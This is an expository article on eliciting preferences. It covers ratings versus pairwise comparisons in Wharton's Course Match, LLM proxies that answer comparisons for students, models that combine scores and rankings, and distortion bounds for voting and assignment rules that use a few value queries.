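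If each answer has an 8 percent chance of being wrong, as the repeated question at Wharton suggests, the chance that all 25 answers are right is only about 12 percent. Even with ten questions, it is about 43 percent. These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because people make more mistakes when two schedules are close in value, and ranking those in the wrong order does little harm. But the method looks for schedules near the top of the student's ranking, so many of its comparisons may be close, and the error rate could be higher than 8 percent.

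The simulation in the table assumed that students never answered a comparison wrongly. In an appendix, Soumalias and colleagues repeated it with ten questions per student and error rates of up to 16 percent. Without errors, the questions raised average utility by 10.5 percent and the utility of the worst-off student by 25.8 percent. With 16 percent of answers wrong, the gains fell to 6.2 percent and 13.1 percent, which still made the questions worth asking.

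This is reassuring about random mistakes. The simulated students were as likely to be wrong about an obvious choice as about a close one, which probably makes the test harsher than reality. But their mistakes had no pattern, whereas a student who always picks the schedule with the famous professor would repeat the same kind of mistake, and the model would learn it as a preference. The test in the appendix also used only ten questions, and in a longer list an early mistake has more chances to affect which questions are chosen later.

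A school could catch many mistakes by repeating some questions. If a student makes one mistake while placing a schedule and answers the other questions correctly, the schedule always ends up next to the one she was wrong about. In the example, it ended up just below the fifth. The school could therefore ask her again to compare each new schedule with the ones directly above and below it. For a list of ten, this would add at most 17 questions to the original 25. To ask fewer questions, the school could do this only for schedules she might receive.

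### Letting a language model answer

Students would need less patience if a language model answered most of the questions for them. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, tested a system in which a student describes her preferences once in ordinary language and a model uses that description to answer about 300 comparisons for her.

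The language model answered correctly only 72 to 75 percent of the time, but it answered many questions, and the researchers trained the prediction model to tolerate errors. In the main simulation, using these answers raised the value of a student's schedule by 19.3 percent compared with using her ratings alone, while asking her to make 20 comparisons raised it by 14.2 percent. Choosing questions well still mattered, because asking the language model random questions raised the value by only 9.9 percent.

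The test used simulated students. A language model wrote each student's description from her true values, including which courses she wanted together or apart, but her ratings contained simulated mistakes and omissions. This gave the descriptions an unfair advantage, because a real student who forgets to rate a course may also forget to mention it. When the researchers halved the settings that produced rating mistakes, the gain fell to 3.9 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

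The language model's mistakes may also have followed a pattern. When simulated answers that were right 70 percent of the time and wrong at random replaced the model's, the gain was 26.5 percent, even though the real model was slightly more accurate. When the simulated answers were right only 55 percent of the time, students did worse than with no questions at all.

Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In a brief trial, OpenAI's o1 was right more than 80 percent of the time, but the researchers stopped because it cost too much. Newer models would probably do better still, but they can't recover preferences that the student left out of her description.

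Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea for auctions in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, using language models that question bidders in ordinary language. Their best design, also tested in simulation, found nearly efficient allocations with a fifth as many questions as a standard method. A school could test such a system on real students by asking each one to write a description of her preferences and answer 20 comparisons, then checking how often the model gives the same answers.

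## Combining ratings and comparisons from the same person

An asker can use a student's ratings and comparisons together. Ratings cover many courses quickly, and comparisons can correct the ratings that matter most for her schedule. The usual way to combine them is to assume that both kinds of answer come from the same hidden values and differ only in their errors, then look for the values that best explain all her answers. How much a comparison should change the ratings depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, which is hard to measure.

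### One set of values, two kinds of error

Let *v*(*S*) be the hidden value of option *S*. A rating *r*(*S*) equals that value plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the student picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*v*(A) − *v*(B))/*s*)), where *s* is the noise in her comparisons. If all the errors are independent, the values that make her answers most probable are the ones that minimise

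Σ (*r*(*S*) − *v*(*S*))²/(2σ²) + Σ log(1 + e^(−(*v*(chosen) − *v*(rejected))/*s*))

The first sum grows as the estimated values move away from her ratings. The second grows when the option she rejected in a comparison has a higher estimated value than the one she chose.

Suppose she rates course A at 60 and course B at 50 but chooses B when she compares them. Let *s* be 10, which means she picks the better of two courses 10 points apart 73 percent of the time. If her ratings are typically off by 15 points, the best-fitting values are about 52 for A and 58 for B, so her one comparison reverses the order. If her ratings are typically off by only 5 points, the best-fitting values are about 58 for A and 52 for B, and A stays ahead.

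In this two-course case, a single contrary comparison reverses the order whenever the ratings are less than σ²/*s* points apart. This threshold is 22.5 points if her ratings are typically off by 15, and 2.5 points if they are typically off by 5. So the same answers can lead to different schedules depending on how large the school assumes her errors are.

Programmers often replace the two noise levels with a single weight λ between 0 and 1, and minimise

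λ × (squared error on the ratings) + (1 − λ) × (logistic loss on the comparisons)

where the logistic loss is the second sum above. The two versions agree when λ/(1 − λ) equals 1/(2σ²), so noisier ratings call for a smaller λ. *HARRIS* (2022), which presents a method for predicting which algorithm will perform best on a problem, uses a weighted sum of this form.

A programmer can easily set the noise in the comparisons by accident, because leaving out *s* makes the noise depend on the scale of the values. With values from 0 to 100, the formula then implies that when two schedules differ by 5 points, a student will choose the better one 99 percent of the time. If the programmer stores the same values on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula implies 51 percent.

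### Where the combined loss comes from

D. Sculley proposed the method in 2010 under the name combined regression and ranking, for problems such as predicting which advertisements people will click. According to *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012), Sculley's method generally ordered items as well as a method trained only to order them, and it sometimes predicted the numbers better too.

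These results are weaker support for combining a person's answers than they seem, because Sculley's comparisons came from the same data as the numbers. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) applies the idea to photographs, training a program to predict both the age difference between two people and which of them is older. The ages already show who is older, so the comparisons add no information and only change which mistakes the training penalizes most. But the school can learn something from a student's direct choice between two schedules that her ratings don't show.

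Adding comparisons can also make the numbers worse. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) reports that the standard way of combining the two improved the order of items in a system for predicting clicks but made the predicted click probabilities significantly less accurate. One possible reason is that comparisons depend only on differences between values, so they don't help keep the overall level right. This matters more for an auctioneer who adds up different bidders' values than for Wharton, because A-CEEI uses a student's numbers only to rank her own schedules.

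An alternative is to take the order from the comparisons and the numbers from the ratings. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* describes a similar method, which first fits the order and then finds the numbers that match the data most closely without changing that order. A school that did this would have to trust the order from the comparisons completely, which is risky if students make only ten or twenty comparisons.

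### Adding comparisons to Course Match

Soumalias and colleagues took the opposite route, starting with the ratings and then correcting them with comparisons. Their Machine Learning-powered Course Match has five phases:

1. Students enter course ratings and adjustments, exactly as in Course Match. A student who doesn't want to answer any comparisons can stop here.
2. For every other student, the computer uses her ratings to train a model that predicts her value for any schedule.
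3. The computer estimates course prices, which determine roughly what each student can afford.
4. Each student compares pairs of affordable schedules, which the computer picks with the sorting rule, and the computer retrains her model as her answers come in.
5. The computer runs Course Match again, using the models in place of the ratings.

Each student has her own model. A shared model could learn faster by using similarities between students, but one student's answers would then affect how the computer valued schedules for another, which might give students a reason to lie. They would also have a reason to wait until others had improved the model before answering.

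In phase 2, the computer turns the ratings into example schedules, each with a value. Some have only one or two courses, and others have five. Course Match values a course the student left blank at 0, but the new system gives it half of her lowest positive rating in case she forgot it. This helps a student who overlooked the course, but if she left it blank because she would hate it, the value is wrong and the system has to correct it using her comparisons.

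The model is a small neural network designed so that adding a course never lowers a schedule's value. It therefore can't fully represent a student who would rather have one accounting course than two. Soumalias and colleagues justify this by pointing out that students can drop courses during a drop/add period a few days before classes begin.

Training differs from the combined loss in two ways. For the ratings, it uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, which makes it less sensitive to a few ratings that are far off. It also uses the ratings and comparisons one after the other. The computer first fits the model to the ratings with strong regularization, a penalty on large parameters that stops the model from reproducing every quirk in the data. It then trains the model on the comparisons alone, with much weaker regularization, so that the model can fit them more closely.

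Soumalias and colleagues say this is in line with Bayesian theory because comparisons are less noisy. Noisier data should have less influence, but a Bayesian would keep weighing the ratings against the comparisons, whereas here the ratings only set the starting point for the second step. Their remaining influence depends on how long that step runs and how large its corrections are. These settings therefore replace λ in weighting the two kinds of answer, and nobody has to state how noisy either kind is.

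The training also uses every pair in the student's sorted list as if she had compared the two schedules herself, so a single mistake that puts a schedule too low in the list can count against it several times.

### Four courses, two corrections

Soumalias and colleagues illustrate the system with a student who can take two of four courses. She can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2. Her preferences are additive, and all her ratings are slightly off. To keep the example simple, the model has just one number per course.

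| Values used | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable schedule | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | {1, 3} | 135 |
| Her ratings | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | {2, 4} | 110 |
| After one comparison | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | {1, 4} | 125 |
| After two comparisons | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | {1, 3} | 135 |

According to her ratings, the two best affordable schedules are {2, 4}, with 122 points, and {1, 4}, with 120. The computer asks her to compare them, and she chooses {1, 4}. Course 4 is in both, so her answer shows only that she prefers course 1 to course 2. The model raises course 1 by 5 points and lowers course 2 by 5, which puts {1, 4} ahead, 125 to 117.

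The best schedule she hasn't yet seen is now {1, 3}. She prefers it to {1, 4}, so the model raises its value for course 3 and lowers its value for course 4. It now ranks all her affordable schedules correctly. Her answers to two more comparisons match the model's predictions. In the example, they leave its values unchanged, although a logistic loss would normally widen a small gap between two schedules slightly.

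All four values end up closer to the truth, but the comparisons don't guarantee that. Suppose courses 1 and 2 were really worth 76 and 75 to her. She would have given the same first answer, and the same correction would have moved her ratings from 75 and 77, which were nearly right, to 80 and 72. The order would be correct, but the gap would be 8 points instead of 1, which could make the wrong schedule score higher in a later comparison that depends on the size of the gap.

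In a second example, the student forgets to rate a course worth 40 to her and leaves another blank because it is worth nothing to her. Using only the ratings she gave, Course Match would choose a schedule worth 70. After the computer fills in the blanks and she answers two comparisons, she gets the best schedule within her budget, worth 125.

### What the simulation can show

To test the system on a larger scale, Soumalias and colleagues simulated 100 students choosing up to five of 25 courses. In the main setting, there were 25% more seats than the students wanted, and each student's favourites came from the same nine popular courses. Students valued some combinations of courses at more or less than the total of the courses' separate values.

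The simulated students left about half the courses unrated, starting with the ones they liked least, and forgot almost half their adjustments. Their ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of 23 points. Soumalias and colleagues chose these settings to match the Wharton data, including how many courses students rated and how often their values contradicted their choices.

With ratings alone, average utility was 79.3 percent of what it would be if the school knew students' preferences perfectly. Without reporting mistakes, it would have been 98.8 percent. Adding ten comparisons per student recovered 8.3 of the 19.5 points lost to these mistakes. The comparisons also raised the worst-off student's utility from 41.5 to 52.2 percent on the same scale, compared with 72.7 percent without mistakes.

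The 98.8 percent figure also shows that almost all the improvement came from correcting mistakes. Students who used ratings and adjustments perfectly would have had little left to gain, even though adjustments can't express preferences about three or more courses at once. This result depends on how Soumalias and colleagues generated the preferences, and real students might care more about features of whole schedules, such as long gaps between classes.

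If only one student answered ten comparisons, she got a better schedule 78.5 percent of the time and a worse one 10.4 percent of the time. The system also helped when students' true preferences were additive. But combining the answers could also hurt students, because the model only approximates their preferences. When the simulation had six popular courses instead of nine, asking students 20 random comparisons left them slightly worse off on average than using their ratings alone.

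Soumalias and colleagues assume error-free comparisons in their main results and, less visibly, when they set the size of the rating errors. Their simulation roughly reproduces Wharton's contradiction rate of 15.6 percent by making the ratings wrong that often and the comparisons never wrong. If the comparisons were wrong 8 percent of the time, as the repeated question suggests, the ratings were wrong only about 9 percent of the time.

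So the simulation shows how much a school could gain if comparisons deserve more trust than ratings. It can't show that they do, because Soumalias and colleagues built that assumption into it. Their conclusion that reporting mistakes affect welfare more than the choice of allocation system depends on the same assumption. In the simulation, letting students pick whole schedules in random order gave an average of 76.5 percent, only 2.8 points below Course Match, but the loss from mistakes would look smaller if some of the contradictions came from mistakes in the comparisons.

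They did run separate tests with better ratings and with worse comparisons, and the system still helped in both. In the second test, up to 16 percent of comparisons were wrong, but the ratings' error rate stayed at 19 percent. Together these error rates would produce contradictions in about 29 percent of comparisons, almost twice as many as at Wharton. In a fairer test, both kinds of answer would be wrong 8 or 9 percent of the time. Asking some comparisons would probably still help, because a second noisy answer about the schedules that matter most is useful even if it is no better than the first, but the gain could be much smaller.

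Soumalias and colleagues suggest testing the system at a real school by showing each student two schedules, the one she received and the one that ordinary Course Match would have given her, and asking which she prefers. This would be much better evidence than a simulation. But because the system is also trained on comparisons, the survey could miss errors that students make whenever they compare schedules. If students choose schedules with a famous professor too readily, the system will learn to assign those schedules, and the same students will then prefer them in the survey. The school could also check how many courses students drop and how satisfied they are at the end of term.

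### Reviewers who score and rank

Committees that award grants also collect both kinds of answer. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2022) analyses a 2020 panel at the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Nine judges discussed 18 proposals and openly scored each one from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). After discussing all the proposals, they privately ranked their top six.

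Seven judges gave enough answers for Pearce and Erosheva to compare each judge's ranking with that judge's scores. The judges ordered 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 22 pairs one way in the ranking and the other way in the scores. A top-six ranking of 18 proposals orders 87 pairs, so the most inconsistent judge reversed at least a quarter of them. Some of these reversals may not have been errors, because the judges ranked the proposals after hearing the whole discussion and may have been more candid in a private ranking than in a public score.

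Pearce and Erosheva's model gives each proposal a hidden quality, and both kinds of answer depend on it. A judge's score varies randomly around the quality. The probability of a ranking falls with *d*, the number of pairs it orders differently from the true qualities, in proportion to

e^(−θ*d*)

where θ measures how closely the rankings follow the qualities. For this panel, the estimate of θ was 0.53, so each additional reversed pair made a ranking about 41 percent less probable. If the rankings had agreed more closely, θ would have been higher and they would have counted for more. The data therefore help set the weight of the rankings, while the model fixes the noise in the scores by formula, at about 0.3 points for a proposal in the middle of the scale.

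In this panel, the scores determined most of the final order. The scores alone gave similar results, while the rankings alone left the positions of the lower proposals very uncertain, five of which no judge had put in the top six. The rankings mattered more when proposals were nearly tied. Proposals 5 and 9 had the same estimated quality to three decimal places, but the model placed 5 ahead because it did better in the rankings, despite a slightly worse average score.

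Pearce and Erosheva argue that their results reflect the uncertainty better than simpler methods do, such as converting ranks into scores. Their reasons are sensible, but nobody knows the true quality of the proposals, so we can't tell from this panel whether combining the answers led to better funding decisions.

The model also assumes that a judge's scores and ranking are independent once the true qualities are known. A judge who is personally fond of one proposal will probably give it both a good score and a high rank, and the model will count that fondness as two separate pieces of evidence. This is a problem for a panel trying to find out which proposals are good. It is less of a problem for a school, because the school wants to measure students' personal enthusiasm for courses. But the school has a similar problem if the same misunderstanding, such as confusing two professors, affects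 both a student's ratings and her choices.

### Blank cards and strong preferences

A single answer can also give an order and some information about how far apart the items are. Some schools that use Course Match, including Columbia Business School, ask students to sort courses into four priority groups and rank the courses within each group. The computer then converts these rankings into numbers. Students don't have to decide whether a course is worth 60 or 65 points, but they can't say how large the gaps are. Soumalias and colleagues know of no data on how many mistakes students make with this form.

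The deck-of-cards method lets people show how large the gaps between options are. The person ranks a few options and puts blank cards between neighbouring ones, with more cards for a bigger difference. For example, if a student ranks schedules A, B and C in that order, with three blank cards between A and B and none between B and C, the standard method places C at 0, B at 1 and A at 5. The gap between A and B is then four times the gap between B and C. The computer then calculates values that fit these positions as closely as possible.

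Earlier versions of the deck-of-cards method treated a person's ordering of the options as a strict requirement, which causes trouble when she contradicts an earlier answer. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) instead gives every possible answer some probability. A person is more likely to use many cards when two options differ greatly in value to her, but she might use only a few or even put the options in the wrong order. The method also learns how each person translates differences into cards, since three cards may mean a huge gap to one person and a moderate gap to another.

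The person sorts a few options in each of several short sessions, and the estimates from one session become the starting point for the next. If a later answer contradicts an earlier one, the method keeps both and the estimates become less certain. In simulations with 768 combinations of settings, the estimates improved with more sessions, and the blank cards added significant information beyond the order of the options. The method also worked well when answers were inconsistent.

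As with Course Match, these people were simulated and their answers followed from hidden values, so the number of cards was informative by design. The simulation doesn't show whether real people place cards consistently. Grillo and Zappalà cite other recent work claiming that reporting the strength of a preference takes only slightly more effort than reporting the preference itself. If that holds for schedules, the sorting system misses information that students could easily give, because it asks only which schedule they prefer. Students at Wharton had no trouble saying whether a preference was slight or strong, and the values they had reported contradicted their slight preferences four times as often as their strong ones.

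Developers train language models on similar responses from people who judge the models' answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose the better of two answers and said whether it was much better or only slightly better. Ten of them repeated some of these judgements three days later and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when they had first said "much better" and 59 percent when they had said "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. There is much less evidence on how often one person's ratings contradict their comparisons, or whether training on both helps. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both from people but used them to check language models' judgements. The models agreed less with people on answers of similar quality, whether people had rated the answers or compared them.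 When a language model compares answers, their order can bias its choice, a problem that rating each answer separately avoids. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that a model agreed with people 63 percent of the time when the answer they preferred was shown first and 69 percent when it was shown second.

### When the two answers conflict

The simplest response to a contradiction is to give more weight to the less noisy answer. Repeating some questions of each kind is a good way for the school to find out which kind is noisier, because it measures the noise in each without treating the other as the truth. The school can't tell from the number of contradictions, since 15.6 percent is compatible with perfect comparisons and poor ratings, or with the opposite. Checking which weight best predicts answers it has set aside doesn't work either, because the test will tend to favour whichever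 kind of answer was set aside.

The right weight may also differ from pair to pair. Assuming plausible error rates in the Wharton students' choices, the ratings accounted for roughly 65 to 80 percent of the contradictions when the ranking of two schedules depended on the sizes of the ratings, but only 30 to 55 percent when the order of the courses alone determined it. So if a student's ratings make one schedule better course by course and she picks the other, there is a good chance that she misclicked or misread something.

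The combined loss partly allows for mistaken comparisons. When one schedule is better course by course, it is usually better by a wide margin, so fitting a choice of the other schedule would mean moving the estimated values far from several ratings. A method that discards the ratings before using the comparisons has less protection against such mistakes.

Asking again is often the better response, because the student may know what went wrong. The school could show her both schedules and point out that she chose the one her ratings put lower. She might notice that she forgot to rate a course, or that she overlooked an early class when she chose. Soumalias and colleagues decided against suggesting corrections to students' ratings, because students would have to review suggestions for possibly dozens of courses and might make new mistakes. That is a good reason not to review every rating, but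 the school could still ask about the one or two contradictions that would change a student's schedule.

The school should let her change either answer, or neither. If the form presents the choice as correct and the rating as a mistake, many students will probably accept that, and the resulting agreement will be weak evidence of what they want. A student may also stand by both answers, as two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects did even after hearing about the money pump.

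Neither approach is enough if the contradictions follow a pattern. Suppose students' choices favour schedules with a famous professor more than their ratings of the professor's course would predict. Asking more comparisons will only make the school more confident in the same tilt. The school can instead add a term for it and assume that a student chooses A over B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(*v*(A) − *v*(B) + *b* × (*f*(A) − *f*(B)))/*s*))

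where *f* is 1 for a schedule with the famous professor and 0 for one without, and *b* is the extra pull in points. If *b* is 15, a student will be evenly split between a schedule with the professor and one without that she values 15 points more.

Twenty comparisons from one student are too few to estimate *b* well, so the school would have to pool answers from many students and assume that the pull is similar for all of them. Even then, the estimate would show only that choices and ratings differ by 15 points when the professor is involved. The professor's fame may distract students when they choose, in which case the school should remove the 15 points before assigning schedules. Or students may want the professor that much and have rated the course too low, and then the school should count the 15 points in the course's value. The school can't tell which explanation is right by collecting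 more ratings and comparisons, but it could ask students who got the professor whether they would choose the course again.

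## Deciding for a group from rankings and a few numerical answers

A-CEEI doesn't require weighing one student's points against another's. But choosing a single speaker for a class, or deciding which tenants would benefit most from a landlord's rooms, requires adding up different people's interests, and rankings don't show how strong those interests are.

Suppose two people have to choose between A and B, and each person's values sum to 1. The first values A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while the second values A at 0 and B at 1. Their rankings produce a tie. If the tie-break picks A, the total value is 0.51, but B would have yielded 1.49, about 2.9 times as much. Asking each person one numerical question, such as how much they value B, would be enough to identify the better option, because subtracting the answer from 1 gives their value for A.

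### What rankings alone can guarantee

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss in 2006, which they called distortion. Let *W*(*x*, *v*) be the total value of option *x* when people's values are *v*, and let *c* be the option that a rule chooses from the rankings those values produce. The rule's distortion is the largest possible value of

max*x* *W*(*x*, *v*) / *W*(*c*, *v*)

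over all the values *v* that people could have. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option. In the example, the worst case is slightly worse than 2.9. If the first person is almost indifferent, A yields about 0.5 and B about 1.5, so the ratio is 3. Breaking the tie in favour of B risks the same loss with the roles reversed.

The loss can be much larger with more options. Suppose 90 people choose between ten options, O and A1 to A9. Each of the nine A options is the favourite of ten people, and everyone ranks O second. If the rule picks A1, the ten people who favour A1 may value all ten options at 0.1 each, while the other 80 value O and their own favourite at 0.5 each. The total value of A1 is then 1, and that of O is 41. Picking O is even riskier, because everyone may value their favourite at 1 and O at 0.

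With ten options, picking the one with the most first places limits the loss to a factor of 100. The winner is the favourite of at least a tenth of the people, and each of them values it at 0.1 or more. Its total value is therefore at least a hundredth of the number of people, and no option's total can exceed the number of people. For *m* options, the same argument gives a factor of *m*². *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) notes that no deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A rule that chooses by lottery can reduce the expected loss to a constant times √*m*, as *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) recounts.

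These limits hold only if everyone's values sum to the same amount. Without that condition, rankings alone guarantee nothing, because one person's favourite could be worth a million times more to her than any option is to anyone else.

The guarantee is much better if we assume that people and options are points in space, and measure how badly an option suits a person by her distance from it. If half the people are at Y and the other half are midway between X and Y, leaning slightly towards X, the rankings tie. Picking X gives an average distance of 0.75 times the gap between X and Y, and picking Y gives 0.25, so the ratio is 3. Researchers have found rules that keep this ratio to at most 3, however many options there are. *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election* (2025) puts the best known ratio for rules that choose by lottery at 2.74, but reports that rankings alone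 guarantee no limit on this ratio if the group has to elect a committee of three or more.

People don't always have to give complete rankings. When a person's distance from an option measures how bad it is for them, *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) achieves a distortion of about 4.24, and the number of comparisons per person grows only in proportion to *m*. If each person answers only *t* comparisons, the best possible distortion is proportional to *m*/*t*, according to *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, so answering ten comparisons instead of five roughly halves the worst-case loss. Distance is a natural model for choosing the site of a clinic, but it is harder to defend for choosing courses, because two students with similar tastes in most subjects may disagree completely about accounting.

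### Two numbers per person

Asking each person for just one value greatly improves the guarantee when values aren't distances. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* analyses a rule that asks each person how much her favourite is worth, adds up the answers from the people who rank each option first, and picks the option with the highest total. Nobody values any option more than her favourite, so the best option is worth at most the sum of all the answers. With *m* options, the chosen one is worth at least 1/*m* of that sum, so the distortion is at most *m*, even if some people's values are much larger than others'.

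It is less obvious what to ask next. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice*, solve this for problems where each person receives one item. Suppose four tenants share a house and all rank room 1 first and room 2 second. Their true values, which the landlord doesn't know, are as follows:

| Tenant | Room 1 | Room 2 | Rooms 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 75 | 70 | 0 |
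| Finn | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Gita | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Hugo | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The method has four steps:

1. Ask each tenant how much her favourite room is worth. The answers are 75, 90, 60 and 40.
2. Pretend there are √*n* copies of each room, where *n* is the number of tenants, and let the tenants pick in turn according to their rankings. Here there are two copies, so Eva and Finn take room 1, and Gita and Hugo take room 2.
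3. Ask each tenant how much the room she picked is worth. Eva and Finn have already answered. Gita says 50 and Hugo says 10.
4. Treat all other values as 0 and find the assignment with the highest total. Finn gets room 1 and Gita gets room 2, for a total of 140.

The best assignment gives Eva room 2, for a total of 160. The method misses it because Eva is never asked about room 2.

The pretend copies limit how far the method's result can fall short of the best assignment. To see why, we can divide the tenants into three groups. The first group contains the tenants whose value for their room in the best assignment is known. Their combined value for those rooms can't exceed the method's total, because the method maximised the total of the known values.

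The second group consists of tenants whose second question was about a room at least as good as their room in the best assignment. At most √*n* of them answered about any one room, and the method could have given each room to the one who valued it most. The group's total is therefore at most √*n* times what the method achieved.

The remaining tenants would get a better room than the one in their second question, so all the copies of that better room had been taken. A room runs out only after √*n* tenants have picked it, so at most √*n* rooms can run out and this group has at most √*n* members. None of them can gain more than the value of her favourite room. The method has that value from her answers and could have given her the room. Adding the three groups gives a distortion of at most 1 + 2√*n*.

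For 100 people, that is a factor of 21, so the method guarantees only just under 5 percent of the best total. It may do far better in practice, as it does with the four tenants, but this isn't guaranteed. The method requires only two numbers per person, while those in *A Few Queries Go a Long Way* (2020), an earlier paper on the same problem, need a number of queries that grows with log *n* for any significant improvement.

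*Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) extends the method to any small number of queries. Each person again starts by valuing their favourite. In each later round, there are fewer copies of each item, and the people who gave the highest values in the previous round pick first. The extended method also uses the rankings to fill in missing values. If a tenant says her third choice is worth 30, her first two must be worth at least 30 each.

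With λ queries per person, the distortion is at most λ × *n*^(1/λ). For 1,000 people, this gives:

| Value queries per person | Distortion at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 63 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 19 |

The second question lowers the limit greatly and the third still halves it, but questions after the fifth add little. For any fixed number of questions, no deterministic method can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor. Ebadian and Shah prove a similar result for choosing a single option, with *n* replaced by the number of people or the number of options, whichever is smaller. In 2021, *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* still listed as a conjecture that a constant number of questions could reduce the distortion to the order of √*m*.

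All these methods assume that the asker already has everyone's full ranking and that only the numerical questions take effort. Ebadian and Shah acknowledge that this is extreme and suggest counting the effort of both kinds of question. That could change which method looks best. With 25 courses, the "two-query" method could need 86 questions or more once the comparisons for a full ranking are included, while 25 ratings would supply both the ranking and the values, though perhaps with more errors.

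### Yes-or-no questions and maps

Some numerical information can come from questions that don't ask for a number. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* includes a method that asks each person for the value of her favourite option. If there are 25 options, it then searches her ranking for the last one worth at least a fifth as much, which takes about five questions such as "is this worth at least a fifth of your favourite?". The method counts every other option down to that point as worth a fifth of the favourite and the rest as worth nothing, then picks the option with the highest total. Its distortion is at most 2√*m* for *m* options, or 10 for 25 options. If everyone's values sum to 1, more questions like this can replace the numerical one, because the favourite's value can be estimated from roughly how all the values compare with it.

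This cleverer method isn't necessarily better for a small problem. If the asker instead used the six questions to learn the values of each person's top six options, the distortion would be at most 1 + 24/6, or 5. The clever method has the better guarantee only when there are hundreds of options. With 1,000 options and eleven questions, its distortion is at most about 63, compared with 92 for asking about the top eleven. Most of this research is about how distortion grows as problems get very large, and *Computational Aspects of Distortion* argues that the next step is to calculate the exact distortion of particular rules.

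An asker can also name a threshold and let people tick every option worth at least that much to them. For electing a committee from *m* candidates, *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) shows that one threshold limits the distortion to 4*m* and about log₂ *m* thresholds limit it to 8. With 32 candidates, using five thresholds instead of one would lower the limit from 128 to 8. But for each threshold, a person must judge all 32 candidates against a number, which may be as hard as scoring them.

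Information that doesn't come from asking people can help too. *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information* (Gkatzelis, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to assign people to facilities with limited places when both lie along a line, such as clinics on a main road. The aim is to minimise total travel. People can rank the clinics or tick those that are not much further away than their nearest one, and the planner may also have a map of the clinics.

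Rankings alone give a distortion of 3, but ticks alone give no guarantee. Suppose four clinics have one place each, two people tick only X and two tick only Y. One person from each pair has to go to W or Z, and the ticks don't show which of those is next door to X. The map alone gives no guarantee either, because it doesn't show where people live. Ticks and the map together give 2.41, which is better than rankings alone. Adding rankings to both lowers the distortion to 2, or to 1.83 if there are only two clinics. Without a map, adding ticks to rankings doesn't improve the guarantee when there are four or more clinics.

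### When the numbers are wrong

The guarantees for value queries assume accurate answers, but people often misstate their values. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* points out that its methods tolerate answers that are off by a constant factor. If every answer is between half and twice the true value, the guarantee for the rule that asks only about favourites is at most four times worse. This tolerance doesn't cover people who forget an option and leave it at 0, because 0 is not within any constant factor of a positive value.

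In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025) drop the assumption that the numerical answers are accurate. They treat the rankings as reliable and the numbers as predictions that could be completely wrong, then examine how well a rule does when the predictions are accurate and when they are not. They again assume that each person's values sum to 1.

A rule for choosing one option cannot both guarantee something when reports are false and come close to the best total value when they are true. Suppose the 90 people who all rank O second report that O and their favourite are worth 0.5 each. If the reports are true, O has a total value of 45 and every other option has at most 5, but if they are false, O may be worth nothing. A rule that offers any guarantee against false reports must therefore reject O, and if the reports were true, it gets at most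 a ninth of O's value.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues propose a compromise rule. For each option, it adds up the values reported by the people who rank that option first. It then shortlists the options whose totals are within a factor λ of the highest, and picks the one ranked first by the most people. With *m* options, the distortion is at most λ*m* if the numbers are right and *m*³/λ if they are wrong. For ten options, these limits are 10 and 1,000 when λ = 1. When λ = 10, both are 100, the same limit as ignoring the numbers and counting first places. No deterministic rule offers a fundamentally better tradeoff.

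A group can avoid most of this conflict by tossing a coin, then trusting the numbers if it lands heads and ignoring them if it lands tails. On average, the group gets at least half of what the better of the two approaches would have given. But people may reasonably object to choosing their clinic's location by coin toss.

When each person receives one item, unreliable numbers seem to do less harm, mostly because rankings alone guarantee so little. The asker can choose the assignment with the highest reported total among those that give at least one person her favourite. This is optimal if the numbers are right. If they are wrong, the distortion is at most *n*², or 10,000 for 100 people, and rankings alone can't guarantee anything fundamentally better without a lottery.

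### Whose points count for how much?

Even accurate numbers can't be meaningfully added across people unless a point means the same for everyone. In the opening example, B won by 1.49 to 0.51 because each person's values summed to 1. Another common convention, which Ebadian and Shah also discuss, sets each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0. The first person then values A at 1 and B at 0, the second values A at 0 and B at 1, and the options tie. With only two options, this convention always gives the same result as a majority vote.

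Measuring the values in money could reverse the result. If the first person would pay $5,100 for A and $4,900 for B, and the second would pay nothing for A and $100 for B, then A wins by $5,100 to $5,000, even though each person's values are in the same proportion as before. The group couldn't choose between these conventions just by getting more accurate answers, because the choice depends partly on how much weight it thinks each person should have.

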